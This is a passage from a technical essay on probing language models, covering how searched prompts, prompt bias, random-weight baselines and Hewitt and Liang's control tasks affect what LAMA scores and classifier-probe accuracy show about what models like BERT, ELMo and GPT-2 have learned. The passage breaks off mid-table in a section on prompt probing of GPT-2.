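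BERT could have scored this well either by reading the sentence or by already knowing the answer. To separate the two, Shin and colleagues replaced every object with a random one, both in the sentence and in the answer key. For example, they changed the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. They then searched for new prompts on the altered data, and BERT's score fell to 56.4 percent. RoBERTa's fell from 60.3 to 29.0 percent. The trained extractor's score barely changed, at 58.8 percent.

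A system that only copied answers from the sentence would have scored just as well, so the fall is good evidence that BERT also uses information from outside the sentence. It is harder to say how much of that information is factual, because random replacement may also have changed the distribution of answers. If it did, a prompt that favours common answers would have lost its advantage too.

### Predicting facts without a language model

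Zhong and colleagues tested researchers' assumption that it was enough to keep the training facts and the test facts separate. In their example, learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help you predict where John Donne was born. They fitted two simple predictors to AutoPrompt's training facts and tested them on LAMA, without using a language model.

The class prior predictor always gives each relation's most common answer in the training facts, and it was right 17.3 percent of the time. Some relations are heavily skewed toward one answer. For "continent", 72 percent of the answers are Antarctica.

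The other predictor, a Naive Bayes classifier, also looks at the words in the subject's name. In effect, it scores each possible answer as

*P*(answer | name) ∝ *P*(answer) × *P*(word 1 | answer) × *P*(word 2 | answer) × …

The classifier estimates these probabilities by counting words and answers in the training facts, and it adds one to each word count so that a new word doesn't rule out an answer. For example, even if "Impala" never occurs in the training facts, the classifier names the right manufacturer for the Chevrolet Impala, because "Chevrolet" occurs there mostly in the names of cars that Chevrolet made. The classifier scored 24.6 percent overall. It scored 62.0 percent on manufacturers, compared with 8.9 for the class prior, and 59.6 percent on membership of organizations, compared with 2.2. The gain on membership apparently came from learning that anything with "football" in its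 name belongs to FIFA.

On one-to-one relations, however, the class prior scored 0.2 percent and Naive Bayes 0.3 percent. The training facts do not help predict capitals, and the searched prompts also failed to beat the manual ones on capitals.

Other researchers had tried to make LAMA fairer by removing facts whose answers can be guessed from a name. AutoPrompt still beat the manual prompts on this reduced version, by 31.3 percent to 21.8 percent. This is only limited support for its gains, because some answers are still much more common than others. Always naming the most common answer scores 23.8 percent, more than the manual prompts do.

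### Prompting a network with random weights

Even if the training facts contain useful patterns, a short prompt might not be able to exploit them. To test this, Zhong and colleagues searched for prompts on two altered copies of BERT. In the random-model control, they reset every weight to a random value. In the random-embeddings control, they reset only the table of word embeddings, which BERT uses both to represent input words and to score its answers. This removed what the model had learned about individual words but kept the layers in between. They also fine-tuned both copies to better estimate how many answers can be inferred from the training facts.

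| Method | Intact BERT | Random embeddings | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 25.8 | 21.0 |

The figures for the damaged copies are averages of the published scores for each relation. OptiPrompt got correct answers for about a sixth of LAMA's facts from a network that had never been trained on text. Nearly all of these answers came from prompts that made the network give the most common label. Languages spoken was an exception. OptiPrompt got the network to answer English for some people and French for others, and it scored 25.3 percent, of which always giving the most common label could explain only 7.3 points.

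AutoPrompt's score of zero seems to clear it of learning from the training facts. Zhong and colleagues think it more likely that a random network was simply too hard to search. On the intact BERT, AutoPrompt had found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95 percent of the time. For the relation "position held", its prompt was

X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ____.

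With this prompt, BERT answers "bishop" for every person in LAMA. It gets 27.2 percent right because about that share of the people were bishops. The filter against cheating kept the word "bishop" out of the prompt but allowed "consecrated", which leads to the same answer.

BERT has learned from ordinary text which words go together, so a search can find prompt words that point to an answer without naming it. A random network has not learned these associations. The random-model control can therefore underestimate how much information from the training facts ends up in a prompt.

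The other five prompts mostly produce "jazz", "midfielder", "politician", "IBM" and "piano". Together, the six relations account for 3.5 points of AutoPrompt's 11.1-point lead over the manual prompts, so almost a third of the gain comes from prompts that give the same answer for nearly every subject.

Even a tiny change in natural wording can have this effect. When LPAQA changed "X has the position of ____" to "X has the position of a ____", the share of BERT's answers that were "bishop" rose from 9.5 to 50.9 percent.

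Searched prompts can therefore learn from their labelled examples, which is what Shin and colleagues had objected to in classifier probes.

### Easy facts and hard facts

To see where the gains fell, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three predictors fitted to the training facts gets it right. The predictors are Naive Bayes and the two copies of BERT that were damaged and then fine-tuned. There are 10,546 easy facts, and the remaining 23,493 are hard.

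| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Replacing manual prompts with AutoPrompt raises accuracy by 26.7 points on the easy facts and 2.4 points on the hard ones. Most of the improvement is on facts that a program could have predicted without BERT's pretraining.

The two gains don't quite add up to the overall one. If one weights the two gains by the number of facts in each group, the result is

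(10,546 × 26.7 + 23,493 × 2.4) / 34,039 = 9.9 points,

but the overall gain is 11.1. This is because each figure is an average over relations, in which every relation counts equally however many facts it has. The relation "capital of" has one easy fact and 232 hard ones. That single fact carries as much weight in the "easy" column as all 791 easy facts about manufacturers.

Multiplying each relation's scores by its number of facts gives a count of correct answers. By this count, AutoPrompt gets roughly 4,100 more facts right than the manual prompts do. About 3,300 of these are easy and 770 are hard, so the training facts did not obviously reveal about a fifth of the additional correct answers.

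About 320 of those 770 come from a single relation, country of citizenship. The manual prompt was "X is ____ citizen", where the blank naturally takes an adjective rather than a country name. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT answered "Danish", and it scored 0.0 percent on the whole relation. Better prompts fixed this kind of failure, as they were supposed to. AutoPrompt's prompt got 43.1 percent of the hard citizenship facts right, and LPAQA's plain "X is a citizen of ____" got 31.9 percent.

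On other relations, AutoPrompt's prompts did worse than the manual ones on the hard facts. For musicians' instruments, AutoPrompt's accuracy was 87.7 percent on the easy facts but 0.8 percent on the hard ones, where the manual prompt scored 7.5 percent. A prompt that makes BERT answer "piano" for nearly every musician will get most guitarists wrong. For official languages, accuracy on the hard facts fell from 57.3 percent with the manual prompt to 43.4 percent with AutoPrompt's.

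BERT may still know an easy fact. With manual prompts, which involved no training facts, it got 41.5 percent of the easy facts right. For example, Naive Bayes predicts that Jan van Krimpen's native language is Dutch, and so does BERT with every kind of prompt. BERT may have learned this from text about him or guessed it from his name. Zhong and colleagues stress that their method can't show which strategy produced any particular answer.

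BERT doesn't necessarily know a hard fact that it gets right, either. "Hard" only means that three predictors failed, and a better one might succeed. BERT can also guess from patterns it learned in pretraining. When asked where Francis Hagerup worked, it answered Copenhagen with AutoPrompt's prompt and Oslo, the correct answer, with OptiPrompt's. Copenhagen looks like a guess based on a Scandinavian-sounding name, and Oslo might be one too.

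The hard facts also put searched prompts at a disadvantage. Predictors that favour common answers get most facts with common answers right, so few of those facts remain in the hard group. A prompt that favours common answers will do badly there even if BERT has stored the facts. With AutoPrompt's prompt, for example, BERT placed the mountain Snowdon in Antarctica, the most common continent in the training data. The 2.4-point gain may therefore understate how much the search improved recall on other facts. OptiPrompt also favours common answers, yet it beat the manual prompts by 8.7 points on the hard facts, which suggests that an optimized prompt can retrieve information that a hand-written one misses.

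### Prompts that favour an answer

Manual prompts also favour particular answers. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) called this prompt bias and tested for it in three ways on BERT-large.

WIKI-UNI is a set of facts with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but every answer to a relation is equally common. With the manual prompts, BERT's precision fell from 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on WIKI-UNI. Its predictions hardly changed to fit the new facts. In an average WIKI-UNI relation, the five most common correct answers cover only 7.8 percent of the cases, but BERT's five most common predictions covered 52.2 percent, close to the 57.9 percent on LAMA. For each of the three kinds of prompt (manual, LPAQA and AutoPrompt), BERT's prediction distributions on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.8 in more than half of the relations.

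Next, they removed the subject, so that BERT had to complete "____ was born in ____". They used its probabilities for the second blank to measure how much the prompt alone favored each answer, and compared these with its predictions when it was given the subjects in WIKI-UNI. The correlation was above 0.6 for all three kinds of prompt in more than half of the relations. On LAMA, a high correlation might only have meant that BERT knew both the facts and how common each answer was, but a model that knew the facts would have spread its answers evenly on WIKI-UNI.

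Finally, they asked whether better prompts are simply ones whose preferences match the test data. They measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

| Prompts | Precision on LAMA | Mismatch between prompt and LAMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 30.4 | 12.27 |
| LPAQA | 39.5 | 10.40 |
| AutoPrompt | 40.4 | 10.27 |

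The order is what they expected, though three averages are limited evidence. Individual relations give clearer examples. For finding out where people worked, the prompt "X was born in ____" scored 40.3 percent, while "X used to work in ____" scored only 11.0 percent. The first prompt is about birthplace rather than workplace, but it elicits cities that match LAMA's answers far more closely.

Cao and colleagues conclude that earlier scores mainly measured how well the prompts fitted the dataset. The evidence for a strong bias is good, but the fall from 30 to 16 percent probably overstates it, because making every answer equally common gives more weight to obscure places and names, which BERT may recall less well.

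In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to OptiPrompt. They restricted BERT to answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace. This reduced AutoPrompt's lead on LAMA from about 11 points to 7, which suggests that part of the original gain came from getting BERT to give the right type of answer. They also had BERT give the answer the prompt made most likely, regardless of the subject. With AutoPrompt, this answered 13.5 percent of LAMA correctly.

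They then tried to remove the bias by subtracting one hidden state from another:

*h*_corrected = *h*(prompt with subject) − *h*(prompt with the subject blanked out)

Both states come from BERT's last layer at the position of the answer. BERT's usual output step turns the difference into an answer. For the religion of Albanians, the correction changed BERT's answer from "Christian" to "Muslim".

| Prompts (BERT-base) | LAMA | LAMA, corrected | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI, corrected |
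|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 37.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| LPAQA | 38.1 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 | 33.4 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7 | 34.1 | 23.1 | 25.7 |

On the balanced facts, AutoPrompt's lead over the manual prompts is 0.6 points before the correction and 0.5 after it. On LAMA, the correction reduces its lead from 6.8 points to 1.0. This is strong evidence that the published prompts gain little apart from their bias. But all of these prompts came from lopsided training data, so a search on balanced facts might still find better ones. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) describes a related attempt to reduce the bias while the prompt is being optimized.

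The correction raised every score on WIKI-UNI, by 2.6 to 4.6 points for BERT-base. With the manual prompt, Xu and colleagues found that it also raised the score of Llama 2 7B, a much larger text generator, from 27.5 to 31.9 percent. Prompt bias can therefore hide facts that a model could otherwise supply, as well as produce correct answers for facts it hasn't learned.

### Wording, names and pretraining text

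Much the same team later studied differences between models. *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) treats a prompt score as the result of a causal process and looks for confounders, which are common causes that make the score depend on something other than the model's ability. The team tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and BART, and found three sources of distortion.

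A model does better when a prompt's wording resembles its pretraining text. On facts about which languages people speak, BERT-large's score ranged from 3.9 to 65.4 percent when only the wording of the prompt changed and its meaning stayed the same. Averaged over all relations, the model scored 23.5 percent with the worst prompts and 46.7 percent with the best.

Predictions also depend on which name is used for the subject. BERT gives Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". For all four models, fewer than 40 percent of predictions stayed the same when the researchers used other names for the same subject.

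The third is overlap between the pretraining text and the test. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, while GPT-2's did not, and LAMA's facts come from Wikidata, whose contents overlap heavily with Wikipedia's. When Cao and colleagues trained both models a little further on Wikipedia passages linked to LAMA, BERT-large's lead over the medium-sized GPT-2 shrank from 16.5 points to 9.4. This overlap matters for judging which design learns facts better, but it matters less for measuring what a given model has learned, since the model learned those facts from its pretraining text.

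Their remedy is to average over many wordings and names instead of relying on one:

*P*(*E* | do(*M* = *m*), *R* = *r*) = Σ *P*(*p*, *x*) · *P*(*E* | *m*, *r*, *p*, *x*), summed over prompts *p* and names *x*

Here *E* is the score, *M* the model and *R* the relation, and "do" means choosing the model rather than observing which model goes with which score. In practice, they sampled prompts and names and gave each equal weight. They then ranked eight versions of the models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most common ranking came up 5.5 percent of the time when each run used randomly chosen wordings, and 68.5 percent of the time with averaging.

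Averaging over wordings makes comparisons between models much more stable, but the average is not a lower bound on knowledge. If BERT can supply a fact under one good wording, its failure under nine bad ones doesn't show that it lacks the fact. Cao and colleagues also excluded prompts found by search, because optimizing a prompt adds parameters and correlations that their causal model does not cover.

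### What remains of the lower bound

A failed prompt still doesn't show that a fact is missing. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested a range of models on each fact in many wordings and found that the models held more facts than even the best template revealed.

The cleanest evidence comes from *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, in which Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two copies of Pythia-410M, a small text generator, the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries in sentences like "The capital of X is Y." Beforehand, one copy had seen other capitals in five different formats, and the other had seen them only as plain statements. After learning the new capitals, both copies completed the plain statements correctly more than 99 percent of the time. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the copy that had seen five formats got 97.7 percent right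 and the other got 0.0 percent.

A model can't score well by guessing when the countries are made up and there are 2,000 possible capitals, so the second copy had clearly learned the facts it failed to produce. Jang and colleagues restored its recall by adding one fixed vector to the hidden state just before the answer, which raised accuracy on that prompt from 0.0 to 92.1 percent. They had built the vector from prompts that don't mention capitals, so it could not have supplied the answers. However, the gap depends on a model's earlier training. A newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 60.3 percent on the same kind of prompt without an added vector.

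The other half of the argument, that a correct answer shows something the model had learned, is weaker. It is strongest for prompts that nobody has fitted to labelled facts. A correct answer to a manual prompt comes from BERT and the wording of the question, although it may still be a good guess. A searched prompt can also carry information from the facts used to train it, so its score is not a lower bound on what BERT learned in pretraining.

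Counting only the hard facts can give a safer figure. By that count, AutoPrompt's prompts recover about 17 percent of LAMA's facts instead of 42, and the manual prompts recover about 15 percent. This is probably too strict, because it excludes every easy fact that BERT does know, and it may still include some guesses.

A better approach is to compare each relation's score with what the training facts alone can predict. For the capitals of countries and regions, the training facts predict almost nothing, so AutoPrompt's 60 percent is good evidence that BERT learned many of the capitals. For musical genres, AutoPrompt scored 55.3 percent, slightly below the 55.4 percent that a program would have scored by always answering "jazz".

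## Control tasks and random baselines for classifier probes

Zhong and colleagues showed that a prompt found by search can pick up answers from its training facts. A classifier probe has many more parameters, so it has more capacity to do the same. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe learns this way. They train the same probe again on random labels and subtract its score on those labels from its score on the real task.

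### A random tag for every word

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, using 45 tags. The control task has the same sentences and the same tags. But the experimenter now draws one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely to come up, and gives the word that tag wherever it appears. In an invented example:

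| Sentence | Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| She switched on the light. | light | noun | verb |
| The bag is light. | light | adjective | verb |
| They light a candle. | light | verb | verb |
| They light a candle. | candle | noun | preposition |

A probe has to distinguish the three uses of "light" to get the real tags right. On the control task, the context doesn't matter. The language model can't have learned in pretraining that "candle" is a preposition, because the experimenter made up that pairing afterwards. The probe can get "candle" right only by identifying the word from its hidden state and using the tag it memorized in its own training. It has to guess the tag of any word that wasn't in its training sentences.

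Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags and 71.2 percent of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. So even the simplest kind of probe can memorize arbitrary tags for much of the vocabulary.

### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

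Hewitt and Liang took hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 model that processes each sentence word by word in both directions and has two layers above its word embeddings. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text with grammatical labels. They compared linear probes with multilayer ones, which had one or two nonlinear layers of 1,000 units each.

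They also tried a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. In "the dog barked", for example, "dog" depends on "barked". The simplest probe here is bilinear, meaning that it scores each candidate word *j* for a word *i* with a single learned matrix *A*:

score(*i*, *j*) = *h_j*ᵀ *A* *h_i* + *b*

The control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always choose the word itself, always choose the first word of the sentence, or always choose the last.

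| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One nonlinear layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two nonlinear layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | One nonlinear layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | Two nonlinear layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

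These are the results with default settings on ELMo's first layer. (The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its results list that figure for a version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the inputs.)

On parts of speech, the multilayer probes were 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one and could memorize about 93 percent of the random tags, so the gain may come from the probe. On dependencies, they gained 3.3 to 4.9 points over the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest that ELMo holds some grammatical information that a bilinear probe can't extract. The larger probes may also have learned to do more of the parsing themselves, and these scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

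Most of the extra capacity was unnecessary for predicting the real tags. When Hewitt and Liang cut the single nonlinear layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points, while accuracy on the random tags fell from 92.8 to 80.6 percent. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, slightly lowered the selectivity of both multilayer probes on this task.

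The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the multilayer probe combined a sign that the word was plural with a sign that it was part of a name. If so, some of the distinctions in the probe's output came from the probe rather than from the model's representations.

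### When selectivity reverses a ranking

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for predicting parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with each other and with a version of the network with untrained layers.

| Hidden states | Part of speech, linear probe | Selectivity | Dependencies, bilinear probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
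| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

On parts of speech, the first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the accuracy on the random tags, which was 71.2 percent for the first layer and 65.2 percent for the second. The first layer is closer to the word embeddings, so a probe can identify individual words from it more easily, and knowing the word helps a lot in guessing its part of speech.

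This shows that the first layer's small lead has another possible explanation, not that the second layer represents parts of speech better. The reversal also isn't general. Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer was more selective with every probe, but the first layer led on both measures with the bilinear probe for dependencies.

### Probing an untrained network

The untrained layers are a random-model control, like the one Zhong and colleagues used for prompts. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3 percent on the untrained layers, within one percentage point of its scores on both trained layers.

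A probe can do well on an untrained network because much of the information about a word and its surroundings survives in the network's output. Each layer mixes the word's embedding with those of its neighbours, using random weights that are the same for every sentence, and the probe can learn from labelled examples how to turn the result into a tag. When this happens, the input, the architecture and the probe's training are enough to explain its score, so a similar score on the trained network is no evidence that the model acquired the ability in pretraining. In the ELMo comparison, the untrained network used word embeddings from the trained model, so the comparison only tests what training added in the layers above them.

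Training improved accuracy more on dependencies. The first trained layer was 9.8 points more accurate than the untrained one with the bilinear probe, and 6.0 points more accurate with a multilayer probe. Hewitt and Liang also describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, who found that trained networks did much better than untrained ones on parts of speech when the probe had fewer labelled examples.

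How closely a random network matches a trained one depends on the property being probed. *No Training Required* (2019) tested random sentence encoders on a set of standard probing tasks and found them very competitive with trained ones where the task depends mostly on spotting certain words. For recent language models, the closest comparison is in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for concepts in a few individual values of the hidden states, without training a classifier. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 with trained weights and 0.608 with random ones, and Mistral 7B scored 0.844 and 0.679, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between word embeddings that survive the random processing.

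A single random network can also be a misleading baseline. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) ran this control on six models of brain signals and found that, for three of them, random versions classified sleep stages as well as or better than the pretrained ones. But two random versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, which is more than many of the gains such studies report for pretraining. Unlike in Zhang and Bowman's experiment, reducing the labelled data to a tenth did not reveal a general advantage for the pretrained models.

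### When the subtraction misleads

Selectivity is lower when hidden states preserve the identity of the word. Suppose one model's hidden states contain only each word's part of speech, while another's contain both the part of speech and the word itself, all in a form that a linear probe can extract. A probe can tag parts of speech perfectly with either model. On the control task, it does badly with the first model and perfectly with the second. The second model's selectivity is therefore zero, although its hidden states contain everything the first model's do. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt what a probe's accuracy shows, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the property.

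Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, ran into this problem when they used selectivity to track when properties become decodable during pretraining. They probed two Pythia language models for 12 properties at 19 points in training. Selectivity was negative at every point for two of the properties: the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the grammatical tree. Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily identify the word, which is all the control task requires, while the real labels depend more on context. The level of selectivity was therefore uninformative for these two properties, but its steady rise during training was still informative.

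For many of the other properties, the control score hardly changed over training, so subtracting it moved the whole curve down. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a signal in the model's training gradients came before the fastest rise in decodability. Using raw scores instead of selectivity changed that order for only one property in each model.

Five of the properties concerned the frequency of words and word sequences. For these, the training and test data shared no sequences, so the control probe had nothing useful to memorize and did worse than a constant guess, which gave it a negative score. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's, so it was higher than the real probe's score.

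Random labels also make the control task unlike the real one, because real tags follow rules. For example, many English words ending in "-ly" are adverbs, and the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective. A probe can learn such rules from a few examples and apply them to new words, but it has to memorize the control tags one word at a time. It could therefore do badly on the control task and still have learned most of the real task by itself. Consistent with this, Hewitt and Liang found that training the probe on fewer sentences was an effective way to raise selectivity on parts of speech, which they take to mean that the real task needs fewer examples than the control.

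### Labels for whole sentences

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. A control task gives a word the same random tag in every sentence where it appears, but whole sentences rarely repeat.

Some recent studies shuffle the labels among the examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for probes that classify the evidence available to a model into three states. Across 13 models, accuracy was between 69 and 91 percent with the real labels and averaged 33.2 percent with the shuffled ones, about what guessing would give. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes control tasks as random labels for inputs but doesn't mention that each word keeps the same label throughout.

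With shuffled labels, nothing the probe memorizes can help it on new examples, so any probe should score at chance, however much of the real task it can learn by itself. The check is worth running because a higher score would indicate a mistake, such as test examples leaking into the training data, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, used a flexible probe that combines hidden states from many tokens to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions. The probe was right 88.0 percent of the time, compared with 31.9 percent for a linear probe, and its accuracy fell to 28.2 percent with random labels. That low control score doesn't show how much of the flexible probe's 56-point lead comes from what the probe learned by itself.

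A more informative control attaches the random labels to whatever shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which hidden states lead to a right answer. Some positions in the text succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well just by identifying the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed. All 50 main probes beat this second control, so they had picked up something besides position. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

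Control tasks can also show that a probe's high score is misleading. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe for the colour of objects had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4 percent of the time for one Llama model, but 88.2 percent of the time on the control task. There are few common colours, so ten guesses probably cover most of them whatever the hidden state contains.

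### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, decided against control tasks. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with prompts like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, whatever the word.

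Linear probes did much better. For each letter, Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict the count from the hidden state at the word's last token, and accuracy was above 80 percent in most layers of all the models. It was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The probes could decode the correct count even when the model answered wrongly. Datta and colleagues also applied the model's output step to the hidden states of successive layers and found that the last layers shifted probability away from the correct count. They concluded that the models encode the count and then suppress it.

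They do not use a control task because no word in the probe's training data appears in its test data, so a probe that had only memorized a count for each word would have to guess. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and a control task would add nothing here, since a probe cannot predict random labels for words it has not seen.

But using separate word lists for training and testing only rules out memorizing whole words. Many long words share pieces, such as the "-ution" in "distribution" and "contribution", so a probe could learn how many i's a common ending contains. Datta and colleagues reply that each test word is still a new combination of pieces. They also tested single tokens, with no token appearing in both the training and test data. Accuracy for one Qwen model was above 90 percent in the early layers, which is better evidence that the hidden states contain information about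 spelling.

The probe's success is weaker evidence that the models had counted anything. A linear probe adds up weighted inputs, so if the hidden state indicates which letters a word contains and roughly where, the probe may be able to do the counting itself. One way to check would be to train probes for letters that the prompt doesn't ask about. If they did equally well, the models probably hadn't worked out the count in order to answer.

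### Subtracting what the text gives away

Another approach is to train a second classifier on the text alone and see how much the hidden states add. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues probed for whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The probe reached 93 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for always giving the more common answer. But a rule that used only the last word before the verb reached 84.7 percent, so most of the probe's improvement was possible without a language model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a text-only classifier by at least 10 points at each stage of pretraining. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a text-only classifier alongside shuffled labels and a version of the hidden states compressed to 64 numbers.

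This kind of baseline is essential when the labels separate two datasets. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, considers probes that test whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The probe learns to distinguish the suspect questions from questions the model supposedly never saw. If the two sets differ in topic, date or style, the probe can succeed without detecting any memory of the questions. Braun therefore runs the probe on random labels and builds the strongest possible classifier from surface features, including word embeddings, short character sequences, length and punctuation. The main result is how far the probe outperforms this classifier.

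The obvious version of this test failed when it used many surface features. In simulations with no contamination, it should have raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time. It did so 3 percent of the time with 96 surface features, but 99 percent of the time with 1,200. The extra features made the surface classifier harder to train on a limited number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 65 to 57 percent and the probe looked better by comparison. Adding more controls as a precaution would therefore have made a researcher more likely to find contamination that wasn't there.

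Braun tested how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, because a baseline that is the same for every layer then cancels out. The change expected without contamination has to be estimated by also comparing two sets of unseen questions. On real Pythia models, that estimate varied more from run to run than the result it was supposed to correct. Braun's only significant result had a *p*-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after allowing for this variation. Selectivity is also a difference between two estimates, and it too can change with the number a researcher subtracts.

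### What high selectivity supports

High selectivity supports the fairly narrow claim that the probe is much better at predicting the property than at memorizing an arbitrary label for each word. This makes memorization a less likely explanation for the probe's accuracy. Higher selectivity is also a good reason to prefer a linear probe with 97.2 percent accuracy to a multilayer one with 97.3 percent.

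High selectivity does not show that the model learned the property. The linear probe on untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6 points, more than four times that of the multilayer probe on ELMo's trained first layer. A researcher also needs the untrained network to see what training contributed. Selectivity can in turn reveal a difference that accuracy barely shows. On parts of speech, the probe was barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained layers, but its selectivity was 10.8 points higher. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the second layer relied less on word identity and more on something the model had learned.

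The difference is also hard to interpret without the two scores behind it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a probe for the capitals of countries had a selectivity of 27 points, about the same as the linear probe for parts of speech. But its top ten predictions included the right capital only 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent on the control task.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends control tasks, but it goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. The probe may have found something that merely tends to accompany the property. Klein's probes for good service in restaurant reviews partly measured opinions of the food, and random labels would not have revealed this because they are unrelated to both service and food. Selectivity also doesn't show whether the model uses the information, because neither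 the real probe nor the control probe changes anything in the model.

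## Later comparisons of prompts, classifiers and brief training

Randomizing a probe's labels and resetting a model's weights are both ways to find out how much of a score comes from the probe's own training, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about which probes to trust. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) applied a prompt probe and two classifier probes to the same model and found that the prompt probe looked best by one control and worst by the other.

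### Five linguistic tasks as prompts

The model was the smallest GPT-2, a text generator with 12 layers and 117 million weights. Four of the five tasks were to label a word's part of speech, a phrase's type (such as verb phrase), a name's type (such as person or organization), and the role a phrase plays in the event a verb describes. The fifth was to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

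Each prompt contains the sentence, followed by a separator and a second copy of the word or phrase to be labeled. After "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", for example, the prompt repeats "Disney", and GPT-2 should predict the label for an organization. Because GPT-2 uses only the text to the left, the repetition lets it process the whole sentence before it predicts the label. Many linguistic labels are not ordinary words, so Li and colleagues added a new token with a fixed random embedding for each label.

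Prompts made of ordinary words worked poorly, so they trained a prefix instead. In each layer of GPT-2, a step called attention gathers information from other positions in the text:

*z_i* = Σ softmax(*q_i* · *k_j* / √*d*) *v_j*, summed over positions *j* from −*T* to *i*

Each position *j* contributes a list of numbers, *v_j*, to the sum, weighted by how well its key, *k_j*, matches the query, *q_i*, of the current position. These lists have length *d*. The sum normally starts at the first token. The prefix adds *T* extra positions in front, and training can set their keys and values freely in every layer while GPT-2's own weights stay fixed.

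Li and colleagues call the method "model-free" because it has no separate classifier. But with 200 positions, 12 layers, and a key and a value of 768 numbers each, the prefix has about 3.7 million adjustable numbers, roughly 100 times as many as a linear classifier needs for the 48 part-of-speech labels. They acknowledge that the prefix could learn a task by itself, so they checked by running every probe on a GPT-2 with random weights.

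| Task | Prompt probe | Multilayer probe | Linear probe | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3 (13.1) | 94.0 (47.9) | 89.6 (38.8) | 12.6 |
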